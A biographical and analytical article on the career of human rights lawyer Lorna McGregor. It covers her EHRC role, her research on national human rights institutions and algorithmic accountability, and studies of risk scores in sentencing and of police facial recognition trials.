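The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary detention. The Human Rights Committee reads this to mean that detention can be arbitrary even where national law allows it, for instance if it is unnecessary or out of proportion to its purpose. A judge deciding whether to hold someone before trial should therefore ask whether bail or an electronic tag would be enough. The same applies when a state wants to keep track of migrants while it considers their cases.

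When used as an alternative to prison, an electronic tag with a long curfew can still confine a person at home for most of the day, without the legal safeguards that apply to prison. Because tagging is cheaper than imprisonment, a state may also use it on people it would otherwise have left alone. McGregor's current research includes electronic monitoring, and in 2025 she received university funding for work on human rights-based solutions to prison overcrowding.

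### National human rights institutions and the EHRC

A national human rights institution is an independent body that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights at home. Unlike a court, it can usually act without waiting for someone to bring a case, but it cannot normally give a binding judgment. It is supposed to criticise government policy that threatens rights, whereas a ministry carries that policy out. Private campaign groups, which choose their own causes, also criticise policy, but a national institution has a legal mandate, public money and often the power to demand evidence.

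In 1993, the UN General Assembly endorsed the Paris Principles, which set minimum standards for national human rights institutions. They call for a broad mandate set out in law, members from different parts of society, and enough funding to keep the institution independent of the government. A committee of national institutions, supported by the UN, assesses its peers against the principles and gives "A status" to those that fully comply.

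The EHRC had A status when McGregor joined its board. Parliament created it through the Equality Act 2006, and it enforces discrimination law and promotes human rights. It can hold inquiries, investigate organisations it suspects of discrimination, and intervene in court cases. It can also help someone bring a discrimination claim, but not a claim based on human rights alone.

Nicky Morgan, the Minister for Women and Equalities, appointed McGregor to the Equality and Human Rights Commission after an open competition. Her term ran from 6 January 2015 to 5 January 2019, and the government announced it on 23 January 2015 in *Equality and Human Rights Commission appoints two comissioners* (2015). The pay was £400 a day for about 25 days a year, or roughly £10,000. The other new commissioner was Susan Johnson, chief executive of a fire service. The two appointments brought the board, chaired by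 the philosopher Onora O'Neill, to twelve members.

It is awkward for a minister to choose the people who will scrutinise ministers. Open competition and fixed terms reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the University of Essex's *Human rights lawyer selected for national equality post* (2015), McGregor said that national human rights commissions "play a key role" in protecting rights. As a part-time commissioner, she shared responsibility for the board's decisions with eleven others, and full-time staff under a chief executive did the daily work. The EHRC's record in those four years is therefore weak evidence of what she did herself.

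### Complaints and dispute resolution

McGregor was already studying such institutions when she joined one. In 2014 she had won £81,817 from the Nuffield Foundation to research how they handle complaints and provide access to justice. Her main collaborators on this research were Rachel Murray and Shirley Shipman. The foundation had also funded her state immunity project at REDRESS.

The project produced two reports in 2017. One, with Hélène Tyrrell as an additional author, mapped how national institutions in Europe handle dispute resolution. The other examined an institution's first contact with a person who has a complaint, when staff decide whether to take the case or refer it elsewhere. Many people don't know which body can help them, and those who are repeatedly turned away may give up before anyone has considered their complaint, which can deny them their right to a remedy.

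In 2019 McGregor, Murray and Shipman published an article in *Human Rights Quarterly* on whether national human rights institutions should make dispute resolution an established part of their work. Under the Paris Principles, an institution doesn't have to accept individual complaints, but one that does may seek a friendly settlement through conciliation.

For a complainant, conciliation can be quicker and cheaper than going to court, and it may secure something a judge would not order, such as an apology. But a public authority usually has more lawyers and more time than the complainant, and a confidential settlement may hide an abuse that affects many others. The institution also has to appear neutral, which is hard if it is publicly criticising the same authority. The case for conciliation is strongest for individual grievances about services and weakest for abuses like torture, which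 the state has a duty to investigate even if the victim settles.

In 2013, before McGregor joined the EHRC's board, Parliament repealed the EHRC's power to arrange conciliation in discrimination disputes. Her 2015 article in the *European Journal of International Law* addressed the wider issue of developing a rights-based approach to alternative dispute resolution through the European Convention on Human Rights.

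### Charity and professional roles

The EHRC post was McGregor's only public office in these years. Her other outside roles were with charities, learned societies and a blog.

She was a trustee of the AIRE Centre, a London charity that gives legal advice on individual rights in Europe, and shared legal responsibility for running it. In 2017 she was on the Legal Advisory Council of REDRESS.

McGregor was a founding co-chair of the European Society of International Law's Interest Group on Human Rights. She also co-chaired an International Law Association study group on individual responsibility in international law, a subject the parties in Jones had disputed, and was a contributing editor of the EJIL: Talk! blog.

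## Directing the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, and the present role

McGregor took on her largest job at Essex on 1 October 2015, when HRBDT began. She was nine months into her term at the EHRC and also ran the Human Rights Centre, which housed the project. As director and principal investigator, she was accountable for the research to its main funder, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds research in the United Kingdom with public money. The University of Essex's REF 2021 case study, *Operationalising Human Rights Standards in the Governance of State and Business Use*, gives the grant as £4,743,734. The university's project page, *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology*, rounds this to £5 million and lists a further £1 million from the university.

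CIPIL's *HRBDT Overview* records that one of the project's founding questions was whether basic human rights concepts needed updating for an era of big data. CIPIL, a Cambridge centre for intellectual property and information law, and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights were partners in the project. Almost 30 Essex researchers, including lawyers, sociologists, criminologists, economists and computer scientists, took part, according to the University of Essex's *Digitising our lives*.

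The project had four strands. McGregor's best-known contribution belongs to the strand on regulation and remedies. The health strand covered partnerships between public health services and private companies, and the surveillance strand was a comparison of police and security agencies in the UK, the US, India, Brazil and Germany. The humanitarian strand included searching social media for signs of human rights violations. In 2015 McGregor became a co-investigator on a separate ESRC project about using big data in the rehabilitation of torture survivors.

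The case study gives September 2021 as the end of the grant, but the project page gives March 2022 as the end of the project. The later date is probably right, since the university wrote the case study before either date and funders often extended grants during the pandemic. Some work continued after the project ended. McGregor and Fussey (2024) deposited its data on digital policing with the UK Data Service as *Human rights big data and technology*, and other researchers can apply to use it. McGregor still has the title of director, though the original funding has ended.

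### Why transparency is not enough

In a post for EJIL: Talk!, McGregor explained why she thought people should stop talking about "killer robots", which they often asked her about. Her research is mostly about more ordinary uses of AI, such as deciding who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment.

*International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* (McGregor, Murray and Ng, 2019) contains the project's main legal argument about such decisions. Daragh Murray was a senior lecturer at Essex, and Vivian Ng was a researcher on the project. Algorithmic accountability is how those who build or use automated decision systems answer for the harm the systems cause. Most earlier proposals had focused on transparency, so that outsiders could see how a system reached its results.

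McGregor and her co-authors agree that transparency is necessary but give several reasons why it often falls short. A system that keeps learning may no longer work the way its makers described. Companies want to keep their code secret, and publishing the rules for selecting tax audits would help people avoid being audited. Even a complete explanation of a risk score doesn't show how heavily an official relied on the score. Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the decision wronged anyone or who has to put it right.

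They argue that human rights law can answer those remaining questions, beginning with what counts as harm. "Bias" can mean a statistical skew, or just something that seems unfair. Human rights law has tests for unlawful discrimination, including indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. It also protects other rights, so a system that no longer discriminates might still be unlawful.

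States must keep their own use of algorithms within the law and protect people from harm by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. This means looking for harm they might cause, preventing it, and providing a remedy if prevention fails.

These duties apply from the first idea for a system to its daily use. Developers should assess the effect on all human rights during design, when they can still change or abandon the system, and build in ways to monitor it later. Users should repeat the assessment once the system is running. A developer that sells the system should specify its proper uses, and the buyer must make its own assessment. A buyer that uses the system for something else is responsible for the result, but if the buyer follows the specifications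 and the design is at fault, the developer is still responsible.

In the article, McGregor and her co-authors are strictest about algorithms whose behaviour people can't foresee. They argue that knowingly using such an algorithm may increase a person's responsibility, whereas some writers had suggested that people should bear less responsibility in these cases.

### An example: risk scores in sentencing

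One of the article's examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS. This commercial program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend by comparing information about that person with data on others. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score properly because the company, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighted the information.

Using a COMPAS score in sentencing threatens, first of all, the right to liberty. The ban on arbitrary detention requires a court to have reasons specific to the person it locks up, but a COMPAS score describes how a group of similar people tends to behave. One of the "red lines" McGregor and her co-authors draw is that an algorithm must never be the sole basis for a sentence. The score also affects the right to a fair trial, and it may discriminate if the underlying data reflect heavier policing of a minority.

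The state is responsible for what its courts do, even when a private company supplies the software, and Northpointe has its own responsibility under the Guiding Principles. Before using COMPAS, Wisconsin should have checked that it worked there. The state's Supreme Court noted that nobody had completed a validation study for the Wisconsin population. Once the program was in use, an independent body could have examined the weighting without making it public. If the score proved unsound, correcting the software would not be enough. The defendant has a right to a remedy, so on this reasoning the court would have to reconsider the sentence.

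The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to take the score into account as long as it did not decide the sentence, and required warnings about its limits. McGregor and her co-authors thought the ruling looked compatible with their red line but doubted that it protected defendants much. Loomis could dispute the data about himself and the final score, but not how the program turned one into the other. A judge may also hesitate to release someone the program rates as dangerous, for fear of being blamed if that person commits another crime, which would make the human decision little more than a formality.

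Judges also generalise from past offenders, often without noticing, which weakens the objection to group data. But a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review, and Loomis could not get reasons for his COMPAS score. The secrecy is therefore a stronger ground for complaint than the use of statistics.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that international human rights law has little direct force against companies, which build most of these systems. The Guiding Principles are not binding, and a company that works in many countries can escape effective regulation in all of them. McGregor and her co-authors concede this, but reply that states are bound, and must pass and enforce laws that control companies. They are right, but this means the framework protects people only as well as their national law does.

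British law still has large gaps. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that powerful developers were too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. Under the 2019 article's scheme, a developer would keep responsibility for its own faults. The committee wanted an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government's response was due on 14 November 2026 and had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

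Another criticism is that human rights are too general to guide an engineer or a procurement officer. Murray (2020) acknowledged in *Using human rights law to inform states decisions to deploy AI* that the area was new and that lawyers were still working out the precise steps for compliance. In *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives*, Lane cites the 2019 article and a 2021 article by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha as part of growing support for the approach. Smuha rejects the charges that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract for governing AI, but warns that the approach will fall short without more detailed rules and better enforcement.

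The charge of individualism is hard to dismiss, because some harms are too widely spread for any one person to bring a claim. For example, constant data collection might make a whole population more cautious about what it says. Murray went on to study a similar problem. YERUN's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of a democratic society?* (2021) reports that he won a fellowship of more than £1 million to research how AI-assisted government decisions affect individual development and democracy.

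Human rights law may also not be enough on its own. *Building Global Algorithmic Accountability Regimes* argues for a web of legal frameworks, including administrative law, because public and private power are now so closely connected. McGregor and her co-authors had offered human rights law as a way of organising other measures, such as data protection and technical audits, and had not claimed that it was sufficient. This makes their position easier to defend, but it leaves much of the practical work to those other measures.

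In the University of Essex's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the project argues that human rights law applies to technology as it does to everything else, and that critics who say regulation holds back innovation, or that it is too late to regulate, are treating technology as an exception. This argument rules out any claim that technology is exempt from the law, but it doesn't settle how much a given safeguard would cost or whether it would be worth the delay. The 2019 article accepts that some safeguards will delay a system's use.

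### The 2018 report and the United Nations

Four months before the article, McGregor, Ng and Ahmed Shaheed, another Essex lawyer, had published a report for the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It covers the benefits of AI, such as more personalised education and help for older people who want to stay in their own homes, as well as risks in work, health and policing, and to groups such as refugees. Its main recommendation is that states and companies take a human rights-based approach to AI, according to the University of Essex's *Human rights need to be at heart of big data and AI* (2018). The article is narrower, dealing with algorithms in decision-making. It is also more demanding, because it specifies when a state may not use an algorithm and what the state must do when use is allowed.

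In the case study, the University of Essex says that these two publications "directly shaped" resolutions on digital privacy that the UN Human Rights Council adopted in 2017 and 2019. They cannot have shaped the first resolution, which came out more than a year before either publication. The team also sent policy submissions to UN officials and met them regularly, which is a more plausible way for it to have influenced the resolutions, but the university removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the case study. There is firmer evidence that the UN Secretary-General used the article, which his March 2020 report cites to support the statement that human rights law provides a key guiding framework for responding to technological change.

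The Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted to AI and human rights on 6 October 2026, without a vote. It affirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI, and calls for impact assessments and effective remedies. McGregor's team had been asking for these things since 2018, though by 2026 many others had too. The law professor Yuval Shany, who describes the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, welcomed it but thought it fell short in several ways.

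### Facial recognition on London's streets

Two of McGregor's colleagues, the sociologist Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, wrote HRBDT's best-known empirical study, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). According to the report, the ESRC funded it as part of HRBDT. McGregor directed the project but was not an author.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. The Metropolitan Police tested it ten times between 2016 and 2019. The researchers observed the last six tests, beginning in Stratford, east London, in June 2018. They sat in the control rooms, spoke to officers on the street, attended briefings and read the force's legal documents.

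| What happened to the matches | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches the system produced | 46 |
| Matches suitable for analysis | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Identity check showed that the match was correct | 8 |

Officers therefore confirmed eight of the 42 matches, or 19%. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, put the inaccuracy at 81%, and Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent*, wrote that 81% of the suspects were innocent. The data don't quite support either claim, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers ruled out or the four who disappeared. The safest figure is 64%, because 14 of the 22 people whom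 officers stopped and checked were not the person on the watchlist. The system's error rate per face was far lower, because it scanned many more faces than it flagged, but that rate is of little use to a person whom the police wrongly stopped.

Both news reports also said the police had commissioned the study. The force had given the researchers access and seen a draft, but declined to use its right of reply. It attacked the findings after publication.

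Fussey and Murray applied the human rights law test for any interference with privacy. The interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. No statute expressly authorised live facial recognition. The police had not published clear guidance online about when they would use it, and they had not properly considered less intrusive methods. Their watchlists could include people wanted only for questioning as well as people wanted by a court, and some entries were out of date.

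The police were running an experiment and a real operation at the same time, which made consent a problem. A person who avoids the cameras is declining to take part in the research, but an officer may find this suspicious. Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful. They took no position on police use of the technology in general.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against a different force, South Wales Police, in a case that the campaign group Liberty supported. It found that the law left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The University of Essex says that the study informed Liberty's arguments, and that HRBDT contributed to a submission by the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an official who oversaw public cameras. In a letter, the commissioner credited the research with "a significant influence" on his guidance to police forces.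 The letter is good evidence about the guidance, but the study's effect on the judgment is harder to separate from that of everything else the court heard.

The Metropolitan Police continued to use the technology. In February 2026, a Green member of the London Assembly called for a pause in the rapid expansion of its use and said it still lacked clear legal authority, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

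### Contact tracing, Scotland, social care and borders

McGregor applied the same approach to several government policies. In May 2020 she and seven colleagues sent evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights about the NHS's planned contact-tracing app, which would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. They asked for full transparency and a human rights impact assessment. They warned that the government might find new uses for the data, and that the app would exclude people without suitable phones.

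The committee cited the evidence and drafted a bill to regulate such apps, with independent oversight. But its report came out two days after the date on the submission, so the evidence probably did more to confirm the committee's position than to change it. The bill did not become law. McGregor returned to the subject in a 2022 article on what governments could learn from contact tracing about regulating AI.

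Later in 2020 the Scottish Human Rights Commission, Scotland's national human rights institution, commissioned her and her HRBDT colleague Sabrina Rau to write a report for the Scottish government's consultation on its digital strategy. *Submission to Scottish Government on Consultation on the Digital Strategy for Scotland* (McGregor and Rau, 2020) recommended making the protection of all human rights a core principle of the strategy. It gave equal attention to people without adequate internet access. Some people could not register for help during the pandemic because registration was online, and a strategy that only restricted harmful technology would not help them.

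In March 2021 the Scottish Human Rights Commission welcomed the new strategy's focus on human rights. In an undated article on its website, *Reimagining Scotland's Digital Strategy*, the Commission complains that the strategy does not refer to human rights explicitly. The two statements may concern different versions of the strategy. If they concern the same version, the recommendation had at most a partial effect.

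McGregor's next report, written with Neil Crowther and published by Essex in 2022, was about older people who receive social care. Its title, *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, recalls her concern about electronic tags. As McGregor and Rau had already explained, sensors that detect falls or give reminders about medicine can help someone live at home rather than in a large care home. But the sensors may be in bedrooms and bathrooms, and a council mainly trying to save money may use them to replace carers' visits. People who could not pay for human care would then get the devices instead. Equally Ours, a British human rights charity, publicised the report.

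The Swiss foreign ministry funded her work on AI at borders from 2021. That work led to *Digital Border Governance*, a 2023 report she wrote with Petra Molnar, which Essex published with the UN human rights office, according to the University of Essex's *Items where Author is "McGregor, Lorna"*. The UN office's involvement gave the report a way to reach governments, but is not evidence that any border agency changed its practice.

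### The present role

As of March 2026, the University of Essex listed McGregor as a professor in the law school and Human Rights Centre, director of HRBDT and, since April 2023, Deputy Dean (External Relations). She taught two modules, one on the law and practice of international human rights and another on human rights and AI. Her former doctoral students include Laura Carter, who received a PhD in 2023 for research on how children's social care in England collects and shares data about families.

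Her recent grants extend beyond technology policy. The profile lists a 2024 award from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council for a study of eye activity under cognitive strain, and the 2025 award for work on prison overcrowding, from a Research England fund that the university distributes. Her most recent publication on technology in the university's list of 30 March 2026 is a 2024 chapter on how to research the human rights impact of new digital technologies.
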